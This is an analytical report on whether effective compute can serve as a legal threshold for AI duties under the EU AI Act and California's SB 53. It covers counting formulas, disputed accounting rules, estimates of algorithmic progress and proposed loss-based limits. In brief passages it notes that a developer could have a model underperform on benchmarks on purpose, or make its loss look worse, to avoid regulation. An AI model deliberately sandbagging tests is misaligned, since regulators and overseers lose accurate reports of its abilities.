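# Whether effective compute can be measured and verified well enough for law

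## What effective compute means and what a legal threshold requires

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. Since 2023, several governments have used that number to decide which models fall under special duties. Once a training run passes a fixed total, such as 10^25 or 10^26 operations, the developer may have to notify an authority, test the model for dangerous abilities or publish a report on it. But researchers keep finding methods that get the same performance out of fewer operations, so a model just under a fixed threshold tends to be more capable each year. Effective compute is a proposed correction that multiplies the number of operations by a measure of how efficiently the developer used them. A law can base duties on the result only if people outside the company can agree on it and check it.

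### Operations, loss and efficiency

Compute is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Each is one arithmetic step, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers in the format that chips use for fractions. FLOP here always means a total, while a chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology, likens the total to the distance a car has travelled. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) calculates that an NVIDIA A100, which performs at most 312 trillion operations a second, would perform about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week at full speed. At that rate, reaching 10^25 FLOP in ten weeks would take about 5,300 chips. In practice it would take more chips or more time, because training runs do not keep their chips at peak speed. The share of peak speed that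 a run achieves is its utilisation.

A developer or an outsider can estimate the total in two ways. A hardware-based estimate starts from the number of chips, their peak speed, the running time and the utilisation. An architecture-based estimate, also called parameter-based, starts from the model's size and the amount of training data.

Which computation counts toward the total depends on the definition. Most of it has traditionally gone into pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a very large body of data. Developers then improve the model by fine-tuning it on narrower data and by reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, partly because fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much compute when they wrote, and partly because developers fine-tune the same model many times. Lawmakers in the European Union and California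 count the later stages too.

Regulators care about compute because of scaling laws, the regular relationships that researchers have measured between a model's training compute and its loss. Loss measures how badly a model predicts data it has not seen. For a given method, it falls fairly smoothly as compute increases. Practical ability follows loss less regularly. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* recounts that early models in GPT-3's development scored close to zero on an arithmetic test, and that performance then jumped at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. The link from ability to harm is weaker still, because harm also depends on who uses a model and how well the targets can defend themselves. Heim and Koessler therefore call training compute a "very crude proxy for risk" and defend it only as a first filter.

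The curve in a scaling law describes a single method, so it shifts when researchers change the model's architecture or the training procedure. Its position reflects the method's algorithmic efficiency, which is how little training compute the method needs to reach a given performance.

### Multiplying by efficiency

Effective compute is the training compute that an older reference method would have needed to match a model's performance. It is a product of two numbers:

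effective compute = raw compute × efficiency multiplier

Raw compute is training compute with no adjustment. The efficiency multiplier is the compute the reference method needs to reach a given performance, divided by the compute the new method needs to reach the same performance.

Suppose a developer finds a method that reaches the reference model's loss with a quarter of the compute, which gives a multiplier of 4. A run of 10^25 FLOP with the new method then counts as 4 × 10^25 effective FLOP, provided the saving is as large at that scale as it was where the developer measured it. The adjustment can decide whether a legal duty applies. A run of 3 × 10^24 FLOP is well below a threshold of 10^25, but with a multiplier of 4 it counts as 1.2 × 10^25 effective FLOP and exceeds the threshold.

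In the main example, the chips performed 10^25 operations. The other 3 × 10^25 in the effective compute figure are an estimate of how many more the old method would have needed. Raw compute is thus a count of operations actually performed, and in principle a complete log of the run would be enough to verify it. Effective compute is an estimate of what a different training run would have required, and in most cases nobody has carried out that run.

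Effective compute is also relative. Compared with a still older method that needed ten times the compute of the new one, the same run comes to 10^26 effective FLOP, even though the run itself has not changed. The figure has no value without a baseline, which consists of the reference method, the performance measure and the test conditions. Heim and Koessler give "4× effective compute relative to GPT-4 test loss" as an example of a complete statement.

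Each part of the baseline can change the multiplier. A training method that saves a factor of four in compute when the test is predicting text might save a factor of two or eight when the test is solving programming problems. The multiplier can also depend on whether the tester measures the model before or after fine-tuning and similar enhancements. By estimates that Heim and Koessler cite, these can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would, while adding few operations, so the timing of the test could change the multiplier by more than the new training method did. Heim and Koessler add that nobody has settled which prompting techniques a tester may use, such as giving the model worked examples or asking it to reason step by step.

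### What the laws count today

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 set the first compute threshold to take effect, with reporting duties above 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked the order on returning to office. Neither of the two laws that now matter most contains an efficiency multiplier.

Under *Article 51* of the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model is classified as having systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, and the law presumes that it has them when the cumulative computation used for its training exceeds 10^25 FLOP. Cumulative computation is a broad term that covers pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning, according to a recital to the Act. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks. It must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. Since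 crossing the threshold creates only a presumption, the provider may try to show that its model poses no systemic risk.

The same article obliges the Commission to amend the thresholds when necessary to reflect the state of the art, and it names algorithmic improvements as one reason. The drafters thus foresaw the problem that effective compute is meant to solve, but they chose to adjust the threshold rather than change how compute is measured. If every developer's methods became four times as efficient, lowering the threshold to 2.5 × 10^24 would have the same effect as multiplying every count by four. If efficiency varied between developers, a lower threshold would still treat them all alike, whereas a multiplier would have to reflect each company's own methods, many of which are secret.

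The EU amended the AI Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which took effect on 27 July 2026 and mainly gave companies more time to prepare for the rules on high-risk systems. According to *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*, a summary by the law firm Steptoe, it does not suspend or defer the obligations on general-purpose models. In September 2026, Article 51 still set the threshold at 10^25. The Commission can change the number by a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation, without reopening the Act. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year, but Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that, as of April, the Commission had not committed to an update.

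California's threshold is ten times higher. Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law on 29 September 2025 as Chapter 138 of that year's statutes, as LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) records. Its text, archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. A foundation model is one trained on broad data, general in its output and adaptable to many tasks. The operation count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. Because the threshold is part of the definition, a developer cannot avoid the classification by arguing that the model is harmless. Frontier developers must publish a transparency report when they release a new frontier model and must report critical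 safety incidents, in most cases within 15 days. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and comply with it.

California appears not to have amended the 10^26 figure by December 2026. The state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definition, with its first recommendations due by 1 January 2027, and the Legislature would then decide on any change. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes the wide-ranging safety measures that California unveiled in November 2026, which were still proposals at that point.

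### What a legal trigger needs from a measure

A quantity can be good enough for research and still be a poor basis for a legal threshold. Researchers can accept a wide margin of error and revise a figure later. But a company has to know whether a duty applies to it, and a regulator may have to defend that answer in court against a party with a strong interest in a different answer.

Timing matters because some duties apply during development. Under SB 53, a company becomes a frontier developer when it starts a training run intending to use more than 10^26 operations. Developers can apply this test to raw compute because they plan large runs in detail and know roughly how much compute they will use. Under an effective-compute rule, the company would have to forecast how well the finished model will perform, and Heim and Koessler consider such forecasts highly unreliable.

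The measure must also give two competent parties nearly the same answer from the same facts. This is stricter than requiring the measure to be easy to calculate. The calculation may be a simple multiplication, but one competent analyst may multiply by four and another by ten because they use different baselines.

An outsider has to be able to check the result, because otherwise the law depends on the company it regulates to report truthfully. The measure should also be hard to manipulate. A developer that cuts its training compute to stay under the threshold, while keeping the same methods, gets a weaker model. A test score is easier to lower. Heim and Koessler point out that if effective compute is based on benchmark results, a company could choose convenient tests or have its model underperform on purpose.

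SB 53 includes most of this list, but not resistance to manipulation. When the Department of Technology makes its recommendations, it must consider how early a developer can tell whether the definition applies, how complex that determination is, and whether parties other than the developer can verify it.

Heim and Koessler use six criteria. A good metric should track risk, be easy to measure, be difficult to circumvent, be measurable before development and deployment, be open to external verification, and track cost, so that the burden falls on companies able to bear it. In their table of ratings they add how often a threshold in that metric would need updating. These are their ratings for the three metrics in contention:

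| | Training compute | Effective compute | Capability evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with risk | Medium | Medium to high | Medium to high |
| Ease of measurement | High | Medium | Medium |
| Difficulty of circumvention | High | Medium | Low to medium |
| Measurable before development and deployment | Yes | Before deployment only | Before deployment only |
| External verifiability | High | Medium | Medium |
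| Correlation with cost | High | Medium to high | Medium to high |
| Frequency of updates required | Medium | Low to medium | Medium |

The ratings are expert judgements that Heim and Koessler describe as a first pass, and a legislator cannot infer from a gap between "high" and "medium" how large an error to expect. Still, effective compute rates higher than the raw count on correlation with risk and on how long a threshold would last, which are the reasons for using it, but lower on every property that makes a rule enforceable.

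The advantage on risk is also less secure than the table suggests. Heim and Koessler write that effective compute tracks risk only as well as the performance measure behind it, and that with loss as the measure it does no better than training compute. It therefore merits the higher rating only when it is based on tests of practical ability. Those tests are the hardest to standardise and the easiest to game, so no single version of the metric could give a legislator both the better correlation with risk and the more robust measurement. Heim and Koessler think effective compute is highly promising and could become something like GDP per capita for AI performance if researchers agreed on a standard basket of benchmarks. For now, they advise regulators not to use it and consider it best suited to companies' internal decisions.

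That leaves three positions on what the law should measure. Some would count raw operations as a rough first filter and move the threshold when necessary. Others would count effective compute, because a threshold in raw operations loses its meaning as methods improve. A third group would set compute aside and base legal duties on a model's results in capability tests.

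## The case for counting raw operations, and how exact the count is

People who want the law to keep counting raw operations point out that operations are physical events, so a regulator can count them without judging how good the training method was or choosing an older method to compare it with. In *Please Report Your Compute*, Sevilla, Ho and Besiroglu (2023) recommended the total number of FLOP as the standard measure for research papers because it is consistent and unambiguous. They also suggested using it as a trigger for safety reviews.

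In its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the European Commission also supports using training compute because it combines model size and the amount of training data in one number that companies can estimate fairly easily, so the law needs one threshold instead of two. The Commission calls it an imperfect proxy for capability but the most suitable one at present.

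Erben, Negele, Heim and colleagues (2025) answer the complaint about efficiency in *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, one of several studies that outside experts wrote for the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's scientific service. They would use a threshold to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models at any time, rather than every model that reaches a fixed level of ability. Better methods do little harm to that approach, provided that leading developers use the savings for larger runs, as they had tended to do when the study appeared. If a smaller model turns out to be dangerous, the Commission can designate it individually. But if a leading company used its efficiency gains to make its runs smaller, a count of operations would rank its best model below its rivals' cruder models.

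Operations are physical events, but they are hard to count exactly. Sevilla and colleagues found that profilers, software tools meant to count operations during a run, sometimes count too many or too few. Companies therefore estimate the total, and Erben and colleagues stress that both of the usual methods give only approximations.

### The two formulas

An annex to the European Commission's guidelines sets out both methods. The guidelines do not bind companies, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them, and since 2 August 2026 it has been able to impose fines. The Commission's publication page dates the guidelines to 18 July 2025 and showed no revised version in May 2026. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law firm's update, dates them to April and July 2026, which looks like an error rather than a new edition.

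The hardware-based formula is:

C = N × L × H × U

C is the training compute in FLOP. N is the number of GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips that do most AI training) or other hardware units, and L is how long they ran, in seconds. H is the theoretical peak speed of one unit in FLOP per second, and U is the average utilisation. If the number of chips changes during the run, the company applies the formula to each period and adds the results.

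In one of the Commission's worked examples, a language model's developer disclosed 370,000 GPU-hours on NVIDIA H100 chips. Multiplying by 3,600 seconds per hour gives N × L. With a peak speed of 989 trillion FLOP per second and a utilisation of 50%, the total comes to about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. The 50% is an assumption. A developer can measure its own utilisation, but an outsider usually has to guess. Erben and colleagues put the usual range for language models at 20% to 60%, which would put the total between 2.6 × 10^23 and 7.9 × 10^23 FLOP.

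The peak speed depends on the precision of the arithmetic, meaning how many bits the chip uses for each number. Halving the bits typically doubles the speed, so using the 16-bit peak for a run in 8-bit arithmetic would give about half the true total.

The architecture-based method multiplies the number of passes through the model during training by the number of operations in each pass. For large language models of the standard design, the transformer, this comes to approximately:

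C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters, the values in the model that training adjusts. D is the number of tokens, the word fragments that developers split the training text into.

The factor of 6 is the number of operations per parameter for each token. In the forward pass, the model makes a prediction by multiplying each parameter by an input and adding the product to a running sum, which takes two operations. The backward pass, which works out how to change the parameters to reduce the error, takes about four more. It calculates both how the error depends on each parameter and how it depends on the inputs to each layer, and each calculation is about as large as the forward pass. The second calculation is needed to carry the correction back to the previous layer.

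The formula holds for dense models, which use every parameter for every token. Mixture-of-experts models activate only some of their parameters at a time, and Erben and colleagues count only those. The formula also ignores the computation needed to relate the tokens in a text to one another, which grows with the length of the text. The Commission tries to rule out cases where this matters by requiring the number of parameters to be well above one-twelfth of the number of tokens in the input. As worded, the condition excludes almost nothing, because a model with one billion parameters would fail it only with an input of some 12 billion tokens. Erben and colleagues more usefully warn that the formula needs refining if most training texts run to 100,000 tokens or more.

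### Counting Llama 3.1 405B

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B is a good test because Meta published the inputs for both methods. The model has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so the simple formula gives 6 × 4.05 × 10^11 × 1.56 × 10^13, or about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Erben and colleagues compare this with a more detailed calculation, which allows for text length and gives 4.06 × 10^25. The gap is only about 6% because most of the training texts had around 8,000 tokens, and about 5% of the training used texts of 131,000 tokens.

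For the hardware-based estimate, Meta's model card lists 30.84 million GPU-hours on H100 chips, and its technical paper, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), reports a utilisation of 38% to 43%. At the peak speed used in the Commission's example, the total is between 4.2 × 10^25 and 4.7 × 10^25 FLOP. The highest of all these figures is about 24% above the lowest. The choice between them has no legal effect because all are more than three times the EU threshold and less than half of California's.

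The agreement between the hardware-based and architecture-based estimates is weaker evidence than it looks. Developers usually calculate utilisation by comparing the tokens processed per second with the most that the chips could process given the model's architecture. A hardware-based estimate using this figure therefore depends on an architecture-based one, and any error in the architecture-based estimate would carry over.

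The two methods diverge further across more models. Erben and colleagues compared them for 23 models in the database of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, and found that they differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. They also cite a 2022 study by Sevilla and others, which found that the methods usually agree and differ by at most a factor of two, even when the analyst has to guess some inputs. Two is probably a usual limit rather than a strict one, because the standard deviation among the 23 models was 0.68, which puts a gap slightly above two only one standard deviation from the average.

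Under the Commission's guidelines, companies may use any method if they document their assumptions and, in their best judgement, the result is accurate to within 30% of the figure they report. Two companies with identical runs of exactly 10^25 FLOP could therefore report figures as far apart as 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.43 × 10^25, a factor of 1.86. Erben and colleagues consider errors of this size tolerable because thresholds differ by factors of ten, so reporting a run of 2 × 10^25 as 4 × 10^25 hardly matters. That is true of runs well above the line, but the same error on a run of 8 × 10^24 would put it over the threshold at which the law presumes systemic risk.

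Erben and colleagues would narrow the gap by having companies report both estimates and taking their geometric mean, the square root of their product. If the estimates differ by a factor of 1.4, the geometric mean is within about 18% of each. In their annex, however, they recommend the harmonic mean, which is slightly lower.

### Disputed rules on what counts

Both formulas require someone to decide first which operations belong to the model, and experts can differ on that by far more than 30%. The Commission's general rule is to count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, with a list of exceptions. Erben and colleagues would count computation that updates the final model's parameters, or that creates training inputs specific to the model's current state. The *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by the large AI developers, recommends a narrower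 count in several respects. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, want the broadest count. They would include all compute a developer uses upstream of the finished system, because any exclusion gives companies somewhere to hide compute.

The table compares their positions. Synthetic data is training data that an AI model has generated. Distillation means training a model on the outputs of another, called the teacher. Recomputation means repeating a calculation during training to avoid storing its result in memory.

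| | European Commission | Erben and colleagues | Frontier Model Forum | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generating synthetic data | Count, including rejected samples, unless the data are public | Leave out if other models could reuse the data | No specific rule | Count, except for free open resources |
| Discarded runs | Leave out if they only taught researchers something | Leave out | Leave out | Count |
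| Training the teacher in distillation | Leave out | Leave out, but count the teacher's work while the new model trains | No specific rule | Count |
| Merged models | Add the compute behind all the combined parameters | Count a shared base once and add the rest; if existing models form a mixture of experts, count only the largest | Add everything if the developer trains the parts further together | Count everything the developer spent |
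| Recomputation | Leave out | No specific rule | Leave out | Count |
| Permitted inexactness | 30% overall | No detailed tracking of techniques that together make up less than 20% | Approximations that together change the total by less than 5% | Reasonable, documented estimates |

In the last row, the Forum's 5% covers deliberate simplifications, such as ignoring minor steps in the calculation, while the Commission's 30% covers every source of error. The simple formula for Llama 3.1 405B leaves out about 6% of the detailed total, so it would narrowly fail the Forum's test.

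The rule on generated data matters more for some training methods than for others. Erben and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, which learned by playing against itself. It needed about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to generate each move and only 10^11 to train on it, so counting the training steps alone would miss more than 99% of the computation. They would count the generation too, because the moves were useful only to the program as it stood at that moment. The rule matters much less for Tülu 405B, which the research institute AllenAI built on a Llama model. One stage of its later training, which used ranked pairs of answers, took about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, compared with about 4 × 10^25 for the original model.

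Ordinary synthetic text lies between these cases, and the Commission did not follow its experts on it. Erben and colleagues would leave it out because a developer can store it and use it for other models. The Commission counts it, and a company that generates 100 samples to select the best 10 must count all 100. But the Commission exempts publicly accessible synthetic data because it may be impossible to tell apart from other public data. A developer could therefore lower its count by publishing the data it generated. Casper and colleagues foresaw this and suggested that regulators still count resources that the developer itself released recently, for example in the previous six months.

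Casper and colleagues consider distillation the most important loophole. Their example is DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with a widely quoted training budget of $6 million. It was trained partly by distilling the more powerful DeepSeek-R1, and the $6 million leaves out what R1 cost to train. They credited the Commission's draft guidelines with counting teacher models, but the final version exempts them.

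For merged models, different counting rules can give totals that differ tenfold. Erben and colleagues consider a developer who combines ten models, each trained with 10^25 FLOP, into one mixture of experts. They would count only the largest component, 10^25, which is at the EU threshold but not above it. The Commission's rule on reusing existing parameters appears to require the sum, 10^26. Erben and colleagues argue that combining models mostly reuses existing abilities, but they acknowledge that developers could use their rule to hide operations.

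The effect of recomputation is smaller but still larger than some of the permitted margins. If the chips repeat the whole forward pass once, they perform eight operations per parameter and token instead of six, a third more. The Forum leaves out the repeated operations because they save memory and don't improve the model's capabilities. Casper and colleagues would include them because they would count all the operations the hardware performed.

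There is more agreement on numerical precision. The Commission, the Forum, and Erben and colleagues all count every operation equally, however many bits it uses. The Forum expressly includes integer operations, as California's law does. The Commission mentions only floating-point precision, so its guidelines do not settle how to treat a run that relies heavily on integer arithmetic.

They also disagree about whether to count safety work. Casper and colleagues would exempt activities that only reduce risks to society, such as training a model to refuse criminal requests, so that the count does not discourage them. Erben and colleagues advise against exempting safety training because it often improves capabilities too.

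Each exclusion also makes the hardware-based formula harder to use. That formula, N × L × H × U, counts all the work the chips did, and GPU logs cannot separate two processes that share a chip. A company that wants to leave out the training of an auxiliary model, as the Commission allows, has to run it on separate machines or use the architecture-based method instead. Erben and colleagues therefore advise lawmakers to avoid excluding particular techniques. The group prefers the hardware-based method for regulation because it is simple and reveals less about a company's methods, although the Forum and Sevilla and colleagues consider the architecture-based method more exact.

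In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), the machine-learning researcher Sara Hooker treated problems of this kind as a reason to doubt compute thresholds altogether. In Erben and colleagues' summary of the measurement point, existing policies do not specify how to handle newer architectures or quantisation (representing a model's values with fewer bits). They reply that a hardware-based estimate stays consistent across architectures and quantisation, and that standard conventions can handle the difficult cases in the architecture-based method, but they accept that someone will have to keep updating those conventions.

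Erben and colleagues' reply is too confident, as their discussion of BitNet shows. BitNet is an unusual design whose parameters take one bit each, so additions replace most multiplications. They suggest that the factor of 6 in the formula could fall to 0.16 for such a model. They get 0.16 by dividing 6 by 38, because ordinary operations use 38 times as much energy as BitNet's. But using less energy per operation is not the same as performing fewer operations. Dropping the multiplications and keeping the additions would only about halve the count, lowering the factor to about 3, so two analysts who relied on the same study could differ by a factor of nearly 20. The hardware-based method is inexact too, because the peak speed depends on the number format. When a chip supports several formats, Erben and colleagues would use the peak for the smallest one, which they admit may overstate the total.

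### Research that stays outside the count

Under the Commission's rules, companies need not count compute that improves a model only through "lessons learnt by humans". The Commission's first example is exploratory research that leads to more efficient training techniques.

Suppose a company uses 6 × 10^24 FLOP on experiments and discovers a training method four times as efficient as its old one. It then trains a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP. Under the Commission's rules, the model counts as 8 × 10^24 FLOP and falls below the EU threshold. The company has used 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP in total. With the old method, it would have needed 3.2 × 10^25 FLOP to train an equally good model.

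There is a reasonable argument for the exclusion. Erben and colleagues regard failed branches and experiments as contributions to the field's general progress, much like the published research that every developer uses for free. It would also be hard to divide the compute used for a discovery among all the models that use it. Even Casper and colleagues, who would count discarded runs, call basic research a grey area and rely on itemised reports to show how each company has treated it.

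Including the experiments would not make the count reflect efficiency. They would be counted once, although every later model benefits from the method they led to. If the company in the example trained a second model the same way, that model would probably count as 8 × 10^24 FLOP even under the rules that Casper and colleagues propose, because the experiments belonged to the earlier project.

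## The case for adjusting for efficiency, and the dispute over the baseline

By December 2026, training methods had improved so much that some models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, the threshold in California's SB 53, had advanced the frontier. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), disclosed that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year, including some of its leading ones, below this threshold. Kaplan added that public estimates of the compute used had usually been too high. SB 53 requires no transparency report for models below the threshold.

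The figure includes reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, so it is not low merely because Anthropic left out the later stages of training. But "most" allows for exceptions, and one commenter there pointed out that the strongest Claude models, Mythos and Fable, may have used more compute. Kaplan also thinks a developer could stay at the frontier in future without exceeding 10^26 in any single run, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology news site 机器之心.

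Changes in how companies divide compute between training stages also weaken the link between raw compute and ability. A post by Epoch AI and writers from Google DeepMind's policy newsletter compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. Scores rose from 48% to 77% on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, and from 50% to 95% on difficult competition mathematics. The reasoning training probably took less than 10% as much compute as GPT-4o's pre-training, and using the same compute for more pre-training would have made little difference. The comparison relies on a guess that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o. A second example, DeepSeek's R1-Zero, does not require that guess. Reinforcement learning with a fifth of the pre-training compute raised its score on a mathematics competition from 10% to 71%.

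A law that adds up all operations gives an operation the same weight in either stage. Epoch AI argues that regulators could account for better pre-training by updating the threshold periodically. It says this is probably not enough when the training process itself keeps changing, because nobody knows how much each new method adds or how the methods interact. This is a good argument against raw counts, but it is also a problem for effective compute, because someone would have to estimate a multiplier for the whole process.

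Caputo warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (January 2025) that laws built around pre-training would suit AI less well as companies turned to reasoning. Part of the evidence at the time was that pre-training seemed to be stalling. Loss figures that OpenAI and Anthropic published in late 2026 show that it was not, but better pre-training also makes a fixed threshold go out of date.

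Heim and Koessler cite safety policies in which OpenAI (2023), Anthropic (2023) and Google DeepMind (2024) used effective compute to decide when to test a model for dangerous abilities. Anthropic's policy called for new tests after every fourfold increase. Scheduling tests this way is easier than deciding who has legal duties, because the company chooses its own baseline and has all the training records, and if it gets the multiplier somewhat wrong, it runs the tests a little early or late.

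### What a baseline has to settle

A legal definition of effective compute would have to specify every part of the baseline, but researchers have not agreed on the performance measure or on when to test the model, according to Heim and Koessler.

The obvious performance measure is loss, but converting a loss into effective compute magnifies small errors. In a simple scaling law, the reference method's loss is:

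L = k × C^(−a)

L is the loss, C is the training compute, and k and a are constants that researchers estimate from test runs. To find the effective compute of a new model, an analyst puts in its loss and solves for C:

C = (k / L)^(1/a)

Early work on language models found that a is about 0.05, so the exponent 1/a is about 20. A 1% error in the loss then changes the effective compute by about 22%, and a 3% error changes it by about 80%. The European Commission allows companies a 30% error in a raw count of compute. To match that accuracy under this formula, they would have to measure loss to within about 1.3%, even if everyone agreed on k and a.

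Benchmarks are closer to what lawmakers care about, but their scores convert less regularly into compute, and the result depends more on when the model is tested. Before its reasoning training, o1 would have had roughly the same effective compute as GPT-4o, and afterwards far more. Scores also depend on the test conditions. Models like o1 do better when they have longer to think, and Epoch AI shows that o3, a later OpenAI model, does much better with tools than without them. A regulator would need to set the thinking time and the tools allowed, and revise both as products changed.

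Choosing a reference method is hard because many improvements save more compute in large runs than in small ones. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) gives an invented example in which a mixture-of-experts design is 1.1 times as efficient as a dense model in runs of 10^20 FLOP and 4 times as efficient at 10^25. A developer that tested the design only at 10^20 FLOP would report a run of 10^25 FLOP as 1.1 × 10^25 effective FLOP, when the right figure was 4 × 10^25. To establish the right figure by experiment, somebody would have to train the dense model with 4 × 10^25 FLOP, four times the compute of the run being measured.

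Davidson thinks that AI companies avoid most of this problem by measuring their progress every few months. They compare each new method with a recent one at a similar scale and multiply the results together. For a regulator, this replaces one impractical experiment with a series of smaller ones that only the company has seen. The errors also multiply, so if each of six successive comparisons is 10% too high, the final figure is 77% too high.

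Heim and Koessler advised against using effective compute in regulation because, when they wrote, only a few papers had measured algorithmic progress in AI, and regulators lacked standard methods, expertise and access to the models. They also worried that published figures would show competitors how far a company's methods had advanced. They hoped for a standard basket of benchmarks, which would settle how to measure performance, but lawmakers would still have to specify the reference method and the test conditions.

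### How far the estimates differ

Estimates of the average rate of algorithmic progress vary widely. The best known comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), in which Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues compared how well published models from 2012 to 2023 predicted standard texts. They estimated that the compute needed to reach a given performance halved about every 8 months (95% confidence interval 5 to 14 months), an efficiency gain of 2.8 times a year.

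Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimate that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. They combined results from many benchmarks into one score and estimated how much less compute later models needed to reach the same score. This method captures improvements in post-training, which a test of text prediction mostly misses, and the study covers more recent models.

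An informal analysis on a discussion forum estimated "catch-up" progress, meaning how quickly later developers can match an ability that a leading model already has, at about 60-fold a year. The sample may explain some of that speed, because later models are more likely to have had reasoning training, and developers may have tuned them for the benchmarks or accidentally trained them on the test questions. In three ranges of ability that did not include the most disputed models, the gain was still 16- to 26-fold a year. Catch-up progress should in any case be faster than frontier progress, since followers can copy published methods and train on the outputs of stronger models.

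Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, questioned whether efficiency improves at a single rate. Earlier work implied that it had risen about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. When Gundlach and colleagues removed important innovations from small models one at a time, they could explain a gain of less than tenfold. Most of the gain they could eventually account for came from replacing an older design, the LSTM, with the transformer, whose advantage grows with scale. Developers of small models had therefore gained much less than the usual figure suggests, and the estimated gain depended heavily on which method was used as the reference.

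Suppose a law sets a threshold of 10^26 effective FLOP, and two years later a company trains a model with 5 × 10^24 raw FLOP. If the regulator assumes that the company's methods have improved at the average rate, the result depends on which estimate it adopts:

| Assumed rate of progress | Multiplier after two years | Effective compute | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halving every 8 months | 8 | 4 × 10^25 | No |
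| Sixfold a year | 36 | 1.8 × 10^26 | Yes |
| 60-fold a year | 3,600 | 1.8 × 10^28 | Yes |

The first two results differ by a factor of 4.5, while two companies' reports of the same raw count could differ by a factor of at most 1.86 within the Commission's margin. The 2024 study's confidence interval alone is wide enough to change the legal outcome. The run comes to 1.6 × 10^25 effective FLOP with a halving time of 14 months, and 1.4 × 10^26 with 5 months. More research would narrow that interval but not remove the difference between the first two results, because the two studies measured progress in different things.

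### A published loss figure

A law could avoid the dispute over a reference method by regulating loss directly, without converting it into operations. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed something similar in November 2026 when he published the company's loss figures since GPT-3.5. AI companies would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. His plan is for voluntary restraint and would not determine who has legal duties, but loss would have similar strengths as a legal measure. As 机器之心 reports, Pachocki argued that loss sums up broad ability in one number and does not reach a ceiling as benchmarks do. Companies can also measure it before reinforcement learning begins.

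Kaplan published Anthropic's figures in reply and praised loss as a research tool, but raised three objections to using it as a limit. One is that loss takes no account of reinforcement learning. The figures below are from 机器之心, and the scores are on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
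| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 scores 12 points higher. In 2024, Heim and Koessler expected that post-training would rarely let a model overtake others with much stronger pre-training, and this comparison counts against that expectation. The relationship between loss and ability also changes over time. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that OpenAI's loss had fallen 4 to 10 times faster since early 2026 than before, without a similar speed-up in capability scores.

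The table also shows why one legal limit could not apply to both companies. As Faisal (2026) explains in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so Anthropic's 0.279 cannot be compared with OpenAI's 0.902. To set one limit, a regulator would have to supply a common test text, keep it out of everyone's training data and specify how to calculate the loss.

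Kaplan's second objection is that a company could easily make its loss look worse. It could change how it lowers the learning rate at the end of pre-training, add other training goals or test the model on text in an unfamiliar format. These changes need not weaken the finished product, and customers do not pay for a low loss. Heim and Koessler had rated loss as hard to circumvent and capability tests as fairly easy, while Kaplan thinks a company that wanted a lower benchmark score would have to sell a worse product or lie. Kaplan is more convincing on loss because these methods are specific and easy to carry out. The argument about benchmarks applies mainly to models that customers can use, since anyone can retest them. A company could more easily understate the abilities of a model that it keeps for internal use.

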